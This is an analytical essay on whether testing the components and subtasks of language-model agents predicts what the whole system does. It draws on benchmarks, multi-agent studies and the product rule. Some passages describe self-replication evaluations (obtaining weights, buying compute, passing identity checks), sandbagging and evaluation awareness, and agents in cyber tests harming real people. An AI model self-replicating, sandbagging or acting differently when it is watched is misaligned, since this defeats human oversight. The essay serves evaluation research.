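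Most products built on a language model contain a lot of software besides the model. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, describe a scheme for testing such products in five layers. In the bottom layer, engineers check ordinary code without running the model, for instance to confirm that a flight-search tool returns data in the right format. The next layer consists of component tests, in which they separately test each prompt (a written instruction to the model), the retrieval system that finds documents for the model to read, the choice of tools, and the filters that block unsafe requests. They score retrieval on precision, which measures how relevant the returned documents are, and recall, which measures how much of the necessary information those documents contain. In the upper layers, they test a complete agent, then several agents working together, and finally whether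 the user got what they wanted.

RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides up a task instead. The task is self-replication, in which an AI model makes new copies of itself without anyone asking it to. The institute wrote 20 evaluations of separate steps rather than let a model attempt the whole task. They cover four areas: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and keeping access to it. In one test the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

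The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60 percent of the time. The top models did best on the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. These figures are more than a year old, so they are a better guide to the method than to what current models can do. The institute had seen no model try to replicate itself spontaneously. Success on individual steps need not mean success on the whole task because, as the institute warned, the tasks were simplified and a model in the real world would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

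A component can also be one agent in a group. Suppose, as Badagi and colleagues do, that a travel company uses four agents: one plans the trip, one books flights, one books hotels and one sends notifications. Engineers can give the flight agent a hundred clear requests and check every booking. In use, though, its requests come from the planning agent, in ordinary language. If the planning agent leaves out that the traveller must arrive before noon, the flight agent may book an evening flight and report no error. It would have done the same in a test, but none of the test requests left out a requirement.

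These divisions overlap, since an agent is itself made of software. But a test can run only part of a system, cover only part of a task, or both. RepliBench divides the task rather than the software that performs it.

A small model that researchers study in place of a large one is not a component in any of these senses, because it is a complete model and will not be installed in the large one. The researchers assume that their findings will still hold as models grow, whereas component testers assume that theirs will hold when they add the other parts. The small model resembles the partial assemblies at Los Alamos more than a component does, but the physicists there had a theory that connected small assemblies with large ones.

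Without such a theory, a result that changes with size is hard to interpret. The AI Security Institute tried to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In small models, detectors that read the model's internal activity worked well whether the task was easy or hard. When the institute tried a larger model on a more complicated task, the detectors became less accurate. Because the institute had changed both the model and the task, the result does not show which change caused the drop.

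### Is a model the same thing inside a product?

Premise 1 holds for a language model in a narrow sense. The model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so given exactly the same input, it will produce each possible output with practically the same probability in any product. In this respect, it is much like a uranium nucleus.

A model is hard to test on its own because the rest of the product adds the developer's instructions, retrieved documents and the earlier conversation to the text it reads. Physicists can measure how a nucleus responds across the range of neutron energies that matter, but nobody can test a model on every text it might read. Component testers therefore have to choose a sample, which may look little like what the model will read in use.

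*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant on the ChatGPT website, where most of the public uses it, with the same model reached through the programming interface (API) that evaluators usually use. The website adds its own instructions and moderation. In each place, the researchers asked 401 questions from two benchmarks, one on social bias and one on safety. They asked each question three times with web search and three times without it, collecting 4,812 responses in all.

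With search off, the website's answers were less accurate than the API's on both benchmarks, but only by about 2 or 3 percentage points. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark it reversed which of the two did better. The model also often answered a question in one setting that it refused in another.

Some of this is noise, since asking the same question three times in the same setting gave inconsistent answers for up to 21 percent of the questions. The study also tested only one model and used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the dangers that worry most evaluators. Still, the effect of search is fairly direct evidence against the useful version of premise 1, because adding search made another component less accurate.

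Adding software can also make a model more capable. Developers often surround a model with a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and break a problem into steps. The AI Security Institute used a standard set of software engineering problems to compare models that had only a minimal scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers. In late 2024, when the gap was widest, better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. The gap had narrowed by the institute's most recent tests in 2025, but the institute was unsure why. Testing a nearly bare model would underestimate what people could do with it, which is unsafe when the ability being tested is dangerous.

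A component may also change between testing and use. Badagi and colleagues warn that a company that hosts a model can update it without telling the developers who depend on it. The product then contains a different component under the same name, much like the altered fuel in the Kiwi-B4 reactor.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a difficulty that physicists never had. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of models sandbagging without being told to. It found none, but in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. Models can probably recognise a bare component test more easily than a realistic trial of a whole system, which would make evaluation awareness a bigger problem for component tests.

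### Why engineers test the parts anyway

Component tests make faults easier to find. When a system that looks up documents gives a wrong answer, the retrieval software may have found the wrong documents, or the model may have misread the right ones. An engineer who sees only the answer can't tell which happened, and the two faults need different repairs. A right answer doesn't show that the retrieval worked, either.

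To illustrate how engineers search for a fault, Badagi and colleagues describe an assistant that starts giving users worse results three weeks after a routine model update. Tests of coordination between agents still pass, but tests of single agents show that one is now sending the wrong dates to a tool because the updated model interprets relative dates differently. The engineers fix this by changing one prompt. If they had tested only the finished product, they would have known that users were getting worse results but not why.

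Component tests also take fewer resources. Checks on ordinary code use almost none, while a test of a complete workflow may need many runs of the model and a person to judge the result. Since a model can give different answers to the same question, one run is weak evidence, and engineers can repeat a test of a small part many more times than a test of the whole system.

The best reason to test a dangerous ability in parts is that testers can avoid running the whole. If a model passed a fully realistic self-replication test, a copy of it would be running somewhere it should not be. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents under test acted against real people.

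These reasons all hold even if premise 1 is not exactly true. If a retrieval system misses important documents when engineers test it alone, it will probably miss them in the product too, and it is worth fixing either way. The premise matters when a component passes its tests and someone wants to conclude that it will be safe in the product.

### The case for testing the whole system

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to compare AI with the full range of human cognition. They recommend evaluating an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They argue that isolating the model is becoming impractical, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They also think it is becoming less informative, because people will use the model with its tools and instructions.

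They admit this has drawbacks. If a system can search the web, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of web search. The model also gets credit for what the surrounding software does, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

Burnell and colleagues still support some component testing. They would divide up the work rather than the software, giving the whole system narrow tasks that isolate particular abilities, such as attention or reasoning, to diagnose its weaknesses. They add that such tests cannot replace end-to-end trials on the work the system will actually perform.

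The preference for whole systems is familiar in older engineering industries. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. By contrast, work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at dangers that do not depend on a particular application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

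A more basic objection is that the list of components depends on who is looking. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a service that checks online content against a site's rules. An outside auditor sees one component that takes a post and returns a verdict. An employee of the company that runs the service sees a model, filters that process the model's output, queues for human review and settings for each customer. Two testers could therefore both say they had tested every component when they had tested quite different things.

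A developer with full access could still take the service apart and test its components separately. The problem is mostly for outsiders, who can test the service as a package but cannot check whether its contents are the same a month later. Neumann and Singh also argue that testing each component separately would miss effects that can build up as components act on one another.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety can't be answered without specifying the context in which people will use the model. One example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. It is malicious because of the attachment, which the model had no access to when it wrote the email. So tests of the model alone can't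 separate fraudulent use from honest use, and a model would have to refuse to write any emails at all to avoid writing phishing emails.

Their essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and several other kinds of failure, and accept that some content is harmful in any context. They also think testing models can give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

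*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This is reasonable, but it addresses where to put safeguards. A developer can have good reason to train a model to refuse certain requests and still be unable to tell from the model alone whether a product is safe.

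Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples looks weaker in light of later evidence. They played down the worry that models could inform bioterrorists, because the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part, though they acknowledged that AI might help with the laboratory work too. The AI Security Institute later found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also found models up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping troubleshoot laboratory experiments. So the model's own abilities seem to matter more than the essay suggested. But the institute got the first result by studying people using the models, which supports the essay's broader point that testers need to look beyond the model.

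### Whether anyone has traced a component score to a harm

One way to settle the argument is to check whether component scores predict harm in use. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 257 papers and extracted 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. About 57 percent of the measures assessed the model and 43 percent its output, with some assessing both. Only a quarter assessed how users interact with the output. Few assessed a full system, and most of those concerned sustainability, such as total energy use.

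The reviewers found no case in which anyone had traced a component measurement to a harm that users experienced, which mostly shows that researchers had not checked. Some of the measures may predict harm quite well, but a developer would have had no way to know which ones. Only about 27 percent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the score.

Applying this finding directly to tests like RepliBench would be a mistake. Nearly half of the measures concerned fairness, and the reviewers' database search covered papers only up to August 2023, before agents were in wide use. Fairness researchers can look for harm in systems already in use, but evaluators of dangerous abilities have a harder job because they want to prevent the harm that would confirm their predictions.

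### An outcome without a cause

Whole-system tests can reveal a harmful outcome without revealing its cause. Neumann and Singh concede that auditors of finished applications may see that something happened but not why. Badagi and colleagues call the top layer of their scheme the most expensive and the least diagnostic. Weapons designers had the same problem with explosive tests.

A developer who replaces the model or adds a tool has a new system, and cannot tell whether an old test result still holds without knowing what caused it. An agent may also pass a test by reaching the right answer through a faulty process. Badagi and colleagues consider this dangerous because the same process may produce a wrong answer when conditions change.

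Engineers can avoid some of these problems by testing a part in place. In the travel example, they can run the group once with a complete brief from the planning agent and again with one detail missing, then compare what the flight agent does. If they repeat this enough times to rule out chance, they can attribute any difference to the missing detail without assuming that the flight agent behaves the same alone as in the group. However, this method requires running the group, which component testers hope to avoid when the whole system might be dangerous.

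## Whether results on subtasks predict the whole task

Developers who want to avoid running a dangerous system need to use tests of its parts to predict what the whole would do. Premise 2 is that they can do this by combining the results. The simplest case is one agent doing a task in steps. An obvious way to combine the results is to multiply the steps' success rates, and several studies from 2026 report these rates along with the success rate for the whole task.

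### The product rule

Suppose a task has ten steps, an agent succeeds at each of them 95 percent of the time, and it has to get all ten right. If failing at one step makes it neither more nor less likely to fail at another, its chance of finishing is the product of the ten success rates:

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Small differences in an agent's success rate per step become large differences over a whole task. If a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, an agent with a 99 percent success rate per step finishes the task 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it finishes 36 percent of the time, and at 90 percent only 12 percent.

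The calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that the agent does as well at a step in the middle of the task as in a separate test, and that failures are independent. Without independence, all one can say is that the agent won't finish more often than it succeeds at its hardest step, and that it won't fail more often than the failure rates of all the steps added together. These limits can be very far apart, as the chances of finishing show when each step succeeds 95 percent of the time:

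| Steps | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

A given number of failures spoils more runs if each occurs in a different run than if they all occur in the same few.

An agent that scores 95 percent on separate tests of a task's twenty steps might complete the whole task nearly always or never. Testing each step more carefully would not narrow that range, much as measuring one subcritical unit more precisely doesn't show whether two are safe together.

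### Agents that pass most steps and fail most tasks

Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAdminBench*, tested agents on the paperwork of American hospitals. After observing real administrative work for more than 100 hours, they built imitations of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. They then wrote 135 tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment and recording the request in the patient's file. They divided the tasks into 1,698 subtasks, and an agent completed a task only if it passed every subtask in it.

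OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's own software for operating a computer, scored highest on subtasks, at 82.8 percent, but completed only 26.7 percent of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's equivalent software, completed the most tasks, at 36.3 percent. Nigam Shah, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026) that the gap, "almost a 50% drop", surprised him. He seems to be comparing GPT-5.4's subtask score with Claude's task score. GPT-5.4's own drop is larger, at 56 percentage points.

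But the gap may not be surprising. The tasks have between 12 and 13 subtasks on average. If subtasks succeeded or failed independently, a success rate of 82.8 percent on each would give a completion rate of about 9 percent for the whole task. GPT-5.4's actual completion rate was roughly three times that.

A second study, *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. It generated about 6,000 tasks for training agents to use a computer's command line, with an average of nearly 23 automatic checks per task. An agent based on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 89.4 percent of the checks, but it passed all of them in only 20.9 percent of its runs. By the product rule, that figure would be about 8 percent.

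Both calculations are rough because they treat every task as average. Some tasks are shorter or easier than others, and allowing for this would probably raise the rule's figures. Multiplication is still enough to explain why agents that pass most steps fail most tasks. It predicts even more failures than the agents had, and that difference needs explaining.

Failures are concentrated in some runs. The agent in the second study missed an average of about 2.4 checks per run. If its misses had been spread evenly, it would have missed two or three checks in every run. Instead, it missed many in some runs and none in others. One reason, as Shi and colleagues point out, is that a single mistake can cause several checks to fail. Even so, 54 percent of the unsuccessful runs failed only one or two checks. Often the agent had done the main work but entered a wrong value or left out a secondary file.

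Neither study shows how well component tests predict performance on the whole task, because the researchers scored the steps during runs of the whole task. A subtask score from such a run reflects any earlier mistakes, so testing the subtask separately might have produced a higher score. Bedi and colleagues read through Claude's failures and found that it rarely went back for information it turned out to need, avoided downloading and uploading files, and forgot details it had not written down. A tester who gave the agent the right information and asked it to fill in the form would miss the first and third problems.

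*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the failures of AI agents and concluded that an agent that is good at separate skills does not reliably succeed at the whole task. In one example, GPT-4 produced a valid travel plan only 0.6 percent of the time, although it met each individual requirement far more often. The conclusion is fair, but one should expect a low overall score whenever a plan has to meet many requirements at once. To find out whether the parts combine in a more complicated way, researchers have to test the same steps separately and together, then compare the overall success rate with the product of the separate rates.

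### Twenty steps, tested separately and together

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, August 2026) tested 19 models on single tasks and on chains of those tasks. The agents worked with simulated web services. In a typical task, a nightly data transfer has failed because a login token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch the latest reading and report it. The researchers wrote 241 single tasks and joined them into 226 chains of up to twenty steps. The agent carries out each chain in one environment, and some later steps depend on earlier ones. Each model attempted every task and every chain five times.

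The models succeeded on 93 percent of single tasks and 74 percent of twenty-step chains, excluding some chains that may have been faulty. Longer chains were harder, but much less so than the product rule implies. Wan and colleagues applied the rule separately to each model and environment and got an average prediction of 41 percent. For GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 94.9 percent of single tasks, the rule predicts about 35 percent on twenty steps. The model succeeded on 72.7 percent, even with the suspect chains included. The twenty-step results are quite uncertain because they come from only eleven simulated environments, but the lower end of the 90 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.5 is 45.5 percent, which is still above the rule's prediction.

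Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that they grade only the last step of a chain and the earlier steps that matter for it. They deliberately made few steps depend on others, so an agent could often finish without doing every step. Successful runs of twenty-step chains typically used only 14 tool calls.

The other explanation is correlated competence. A model that succeeds at the early steps in an environment tends to succeed at the later ones too, so its failures fall mostly in the environments it handles badly.

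The results do not show how much each explanation contributes. If GPT-5.5 had needed to get only six steps right, with an independent 94.9 percent chance on each, it would have finished 73 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. So the product rule could be correct and the assumed number of necessary steps wrong. Researchers could settle this by grading every step in the chained runs.

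A tester who evaluates a dangerous ability by listing twenty steps and multiplying their success rates may be counting steps that the agent can skip, and may be treating failures as independent when they tend to occur together. Both mistakes make the whole task look harder for the agent than it is.

The averages also don't show that some chains went much worse than the rest. Outside the suspect chains, 219 twenty-step runs failed. In 169 of them, the agent left the simulated services in the correct state but submitted a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of those 169 runs came from two environments, and in one of them the models passed only 4.2 percent of the time.

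Wan and colleagues' own component tests missed a problem with the suspect chains. Before accepting a step, they checked that an AI model could solve it in at least three of ten attempts, but they did not run the same check on the assembled chains. The models failed all 95 attempts at each of 18 chains, out of 226 in total. A prepared solution passes these chains, so they are possible, but the grader checks intermediate steps that are not in the instructions. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models failed for that reason or because the chains are too hard.

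### Whether correlated errors help or hurt

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, take the opposite view of correlation. They argue that success falls faster than the product rule implies because a confused agent tends to stay confused, which makes errors positively correlated. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. Average success fell from 76 percent on tasks of up to five minutes to 52 percent on tasks of two hours or more.

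This gets the effect of correlation backwards. Take two steps that each fail 10 percent of the time. Adding the two failure rates gives 20 percent, but that counts the runs in which both steps fail twice. Correcting for this gives:

P(both succeed) = 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + P(both fail) = 0.8 + P(both fail)

If each of the two steps fails in 10 percent of runs and the failures are independent, both steps fail in 1 percent of runs, and by the product rule the agent finishes 81 percent of runs. If the failures are positively correlated, both steps fail in the same run more often, so the agent finishes more than 81 percent of runs, up to 90 percent if the steps always fail together. If the failures are negatively correlated, the agent finishes less than 81 percent of runs, but at least 80 percent.

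The same holds for longer tasks as long as an agent that has succeeded so far is more likely than usual to succeed at the next step. When failures bunch together but their average number stays the same, there are usually more runs with many failures and also more runs with none. Khanal and colleagues correctly show in an appendix that positive correlation makes the number of failed steps vary more from run to run, but they treat this as lowering the chance of a run with no failures. For two steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time and always fail together, their formula caps the chance of success at about 75 percent, when the true figure is 90.

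Confusion after a mistake doesn't make an agent do worse than the product rule predicts, though they reasonably expect such confusion. If every step is necessary, an agent that makes an uncorrected mistake at step three has already failed the run, and staying confused until step twenty doesn't change that. The agent would do worse than the product rule predicts only if it found later steps harder even after getting everything right so far. That could well happen, for example because it has more to keep track of as the run goes on. Separate tests would then have overestimated the success rates of the later steps, which is a failure of premise 1 rather than an effect of correlation.

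Their data do not clearly show that success falls faster than the rule implies, either. They treat a long task as equivalent to four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks, so they calculate that it should have succeeded on 33 percent of long ones, and they report that it managed only 22 percent. By the same calculation, though, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the rule implies, some only slightly. On medium-length tasks, which they treat as two short ones, the models split about evenly. The comparison is a weak test of the rule in either direction, because the short tasks are not steps of the long ones and the factor of four is an assumption.

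Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into independent short segments, and estimate that this would raise the success rate close to that of a single short task. But the agent would have to succeed at every segment. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9 percent of short tasks, so it would complete four independent segments 74 percent of the time. Without splitting, it succeeded on about 80 percent of the longest tasks. Splitting can still help if someone checks each segment and repeats the ones that failed, but then the benefit comes from the checking.

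### Working wholes from faulty parts

An agent can also complete a task after failing tests of its parts. In *Imaging-101*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 57 tasks that involved writing programs to turn raw scientific measurements into images, such as medical scans or pictures of black holes. In separate runs, they tested whether each model could plan a suitable method, write the individual functions when given a correct plan, and produce a complete working program from scratch.

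Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 17 working programs. In 11 of those 17 cases, it had failed the test of at least one function. The full results show how often it produced a working program, depending on how it had done in the other two tests:

| | Correct plan | Incorrect plan |
|---|---|---|
| All functions correct | 5 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| At least one function incorrect | 8 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

The numbers are small, but the component tests clearly had some predictive value. Claude succeeded most often when it had passed both, and a correct plan seems to have mattered more than correct functions. Claude still failed in two of the seven cases where it had passed both tests. Chen and colleagues attribute those failures to integration, meaning that parts of the program did not fit together, for example because they were written for data in different shapes.

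There are several possible reasons why Claude succeeded at the whole task even when some functions were incorrect. When it ran the complete program, it saw error messages and measures of image quality, and it could revise its work up to five times. Running the parts together often revealed a mistake in one of them, which Claude then had a chance to fix.

The tests of functions were also stricter than the test of the complete program. A function had to reproduce a reference solution's numbers, sometimes to within one part in ten billion. A function that used a different convention for signs or scales would fail, even if the rest of the program could have used the same convention. The complete program only had to produce an image nearly as good as the reference.

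Sometimes a worse method was good enough to pass the test. In one task, Claude had to reconstruct a moving image of a black hole, and the instructions included a hint to model how features move smoothly from one frame to the next. Claude's plan instead treated the scene as almost still, with random changes between frames. The experts who reviewed the plan marked it as incorrect, but the program passed because the black hole in the test data moved slowly. The same method might well have failed with faster motion.

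Recovery depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong, and not every mistake produces an error message. In another of the imaging tasks, a program that skips a necessary conversion runs normally and returns a plausible but incorrect picture. None of the seven models planned the conversion correctly. Santos (2026) found something similar in a small study of tax decisions, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*. His systems handled timeouts and a tool outage, but a single false record in the correct format made all of them less accurate.

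### What an agent can do and what it does every time

An average success rate of 50 percent can mean that an agent always succeeds at half of the tasks, or that it succeeds at every task half of the time. Wan and colleagues could distinguish these cases because each model made five attempts at each task. The 19 models differed much more in how reliably they passed tasks than in how many they could pass at all. The share of tasks that a model passed at least once ranged from 85 to 92 percent, while the share that it passed all five times ranged from 42 to 86 percent.

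Here too, failures were concentrated in certain tasks. The least reliable model, GPT-5.4 mini, succeeded in 68.5 percent of its attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every attempt at every task, it would have passed only 15 percent of tasks on all five attempts. It actually passed 42 percent, because some tasks were consistently easy for it.

The right measure depends on what the tester is worried about. A hospital that wants to automate its paperwork needs an agent that gets it right nearly every time, and a high score on subtasks is poor evidence of that. Someone testing for a dangerous ability should worry about an agent that can succeed at all, since one success may be enough to cause harm.

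The product rule can be falsely reassuring in the second case. An agent that succeeds half the time at each of ten independent steps finishes the whole task about once in a thousand runs. But software is easy to rerun, and over a thousand independent runs the agent would have a 62 percent chance of finishing at least once. If it could detect each failed step and try that step up to four times, it would finish 52 percent of the time in a single run.

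Those figures depend on failures happening by chance. If the agent lacks some piece of knowledge, it may fail the same way every time. Real attempts can also be hard to repeat because they have consequences, such as alerting someone or changing data permanently. Wan and colleagues make this point about agents in ordinary business use.

I think the reasonable conclusion from passed subtasks is therefore different for the two kinds of tester.

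Passing the subtasks is not enough reason for a hospital to trust an agent with whole tasks. But if an agent has passed a test of every step towards something dangerous, developers have good reason to take precautions before anyone has seen it do the whole task, even if the product of its success rates on the steps is small.

### When a failed step puts the whole out of reach

An agent that can't do a necessary step can't do the whole task. This is the strongest conclusion that component tests can support, because it doesn't require multiplying success rates or assuming that steps are independent. It is also the conclusion developers most want to draw about dangerous abilities, but it is easy to draw too soon.

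Failure on a step predicts failure on the whole task only if the step is necessary. Claude's black hole program worked without the method that the instructions suggested, and agents in the chained tasks finished without doing every step. Models' difficulty with the later steps in RepliBench, the self-replication tests, is reassuring only to the extent that there is no easier route to a lasting copy. There must also be no person or other agent to do the step for the agent being tested.

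Before concluding that an agent is bad at a step, testers need to be sure that it failed at that step and not an earlier one. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied security agents that had to find a piece of information, do some other work and then use what they had found. Many runs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed before it found the information, so those runs showed nothing about whether it could use the information later, though the final results made it seem bad at doing so. This favours component tests, because a tester who examines one step separately can give the agent everything it needs to attempt that step.

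An agent may also fail because of how the testers set it up. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8 percent of the hospital tasks when it worked from screenshots in the researchers' standard software, and 36.3 percent in Anthropic's software. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of the results, it completed 51.9 percent in the standard software when it received a structured description of each page instead of a screenshot. Training can make a similar difference. Bedi and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 on 100 of their tasks, and its success rate on the other 35 rose by 23 percentage points to 40 percent. Before concluding that a model can't do a step, testers should make a serious effort to help it succeed.

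Tests also need enough attempts. An agent that fails all five attempts could still have a success rate as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Some doubt remains even about the 18 chains that every model failed. The 95 attempts at each chain came from only 19 models, and a model that fails once is likely to fail again. Wan and colleagues allow for this and calculate that a model's chance of passing such a chain at least once in five attempts could be as high as 14.6 percent.

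Finally, a result for one model may not hold for the next. Shao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a hint to help it past the point where it got stuck, and it found the information in 95 percent of runs, compared with 66 percent when it received an irrelevant message of the same length. When they repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint made that model less likely to find the information, and finding it no longer reliably predicted whether the model would finish the task.

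## What changes when components interact

Premise 2 is that testers can combine results on the parts to predict the whole. This is easier when a single agent does a task in steps, although even then the product rule often gives the wrong answer. In a system with several components, one component can change what another does, so testers also need to know how each part responds to the others.

### Additive, threshold and feedback effects

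An effect is additive if each component contributes the same amount regardless of what the others are doing. For example, two programs that each need 3 gigabytes of memory need 6 when they run together, so measuring each one separately is enough to predict the total.

In a threshold effect, the components' combined contributions cause little visible change until they pass a limit, and then the system's behaviour changes abruptly. On a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, two memory-intensive programs may run normally, but opening a third may slow the machine sharply. Testing the components separately is still enough to predict this, provided the tester knows about the limit.

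A feedback effect occurs when a component's output comes back to it as input. Suppose two colleagues go on holiday and each sets up an automatic email reply. If one reply reaches the other mailbox, the two systems may keep replying to each other until somebody notices. Testing each one separately would not reveal the loop, because the person sending the test message would not reply automatically.

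A system with thresholds and feedback can still be predictable. Two subcritical units placed close together have both, but a physicist can calculate what will happen because the neutrons' effects add together.

AI components mostly pass each other text, and the effect of a text depends on its content, so ten messages do not have ten times the effect of one. Deleting the word "not" from an instruction can reverse what the recipient does, while a page of extra background may change nothing. No single number therefore describes how strongly one agent influences another, whereas a single number can describe the effect of neutrons passing between two units.

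*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves mathematically that combining safe components can produce an unsafe system. In its model, agents can send each other numbers, and a system is unsafe if any agent ever requests a program from a forbidden set. The proof uses two agents. One never requests anything, and the other halts on every input when it is alone. Each is therefore safe on every input in isolation, but the pair is unsafe. The agents are contrived, and the proof does not show that such pairs are common. But because they exist, even a perfect test of each agent alone cannot guarantee in general that two agents are safe together.

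### A cascade in a workplace chatbot

Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to describe how effects accumulate as components pass their outputs along. Their example is a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff.

An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The system looks up the employee's recent messages, which are about project deadlines and working late at night. An outside AI service then classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan. The company's server receives the plan and sends it, along with the background, to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis. The employee, who was expressing a moment of stress, now has a high-priority case and a formal report on file.

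Neumann and Singh do not say whether any component malfunctioned, but the same outcome could have occurred even if they all worked as designed. The database found relevant messages. The outside service received a complaint of stress alongside evidence of overwork, and it may have been designed to err on the side of caution. The language model followed the plan it was given.

The outside service's developers might well have caught the problem by testing it on cases like this. But they would have needed to know that the service would receive old work messages along with the employee's sentence, which is a fact about the system rather than the service. The service also applies a threshold that turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no, so one more late-night message in the search results could make the difference between a sympathetic reply and a formal report.

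Neumann and Singh conclude that AI supply chains, meaning the organisations and components behind a product, are not modular. They borrow a comparison between a salad and a soup. A cook can easily take one ingredient out of a salad, but when a soup tastes wrong, the cook may not know which ingredient is responsible, or the fault may lie in the combination. Components may form loops, or run only under certain conditions. Agents make this harder by choosing tools as they work, so part of the chain may not exist until someone uses the product.

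Neumann and Singh accept that some components remain separable and can be audited individually. Code that checks whether a date is valid, for example, will give the same answer in any product. The soup is only an analogy and the chatbot is hypothetical, so neither shows how much interaction matters in practice. To find that out, researchers have to run the same task with one agent and with several.

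### Single agents compared with groups

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the others, a coordinator directed the work, the agents debated as equals, or the team did some of both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, with the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget.

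Teams of AI agents did best on financial analysis, where the success rate rose from 34.9 percent for a single agent to 63.1 percent for a team with a coordinator. They did worst on planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, where the success rate fell from 56.8 percent for a single agent to 17.0 percent for agents working separately. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was close to zero.

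The main difference seems to be whether the work divides naturally. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In the planning tasks, the steps had to be done in order. A single agent could build a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between them used up the budget.

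Kim and colleagues also tried to predict how well each combination would do from measurements such as the single agent's score and the number of tools. Their statistical model picked the best design for 87 percent of the combinations not used to fit it, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But it accounted for only about 37 percent of the variation in success rates, and predicted them poorly on a benchmark it had not been fitted to. So measurements like these can help a developer choose a design, but are a poor guide to how well that design will work. The models tested, such as GPT-5, are also more than a year old.

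Some errors occurred only in teams. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages, were absent when agents worked separately, but their rate was 1.8 percent with a coordinator and 12.4 percent in the most complicated design. On the other hand, a coordinator reduced the rate at which agents overlooked something already established from between 16 and 25 percent to about 8 percent. (The most dramatic figure in the study, that separate agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, measures extra work. By the researchers' other measure, teams' error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.)

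These results are about competence. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team of AI agents follows its developer's rules of conduct as well as a single agent does. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested Anthropic's models. They wrote 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with those rules. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client in situations based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

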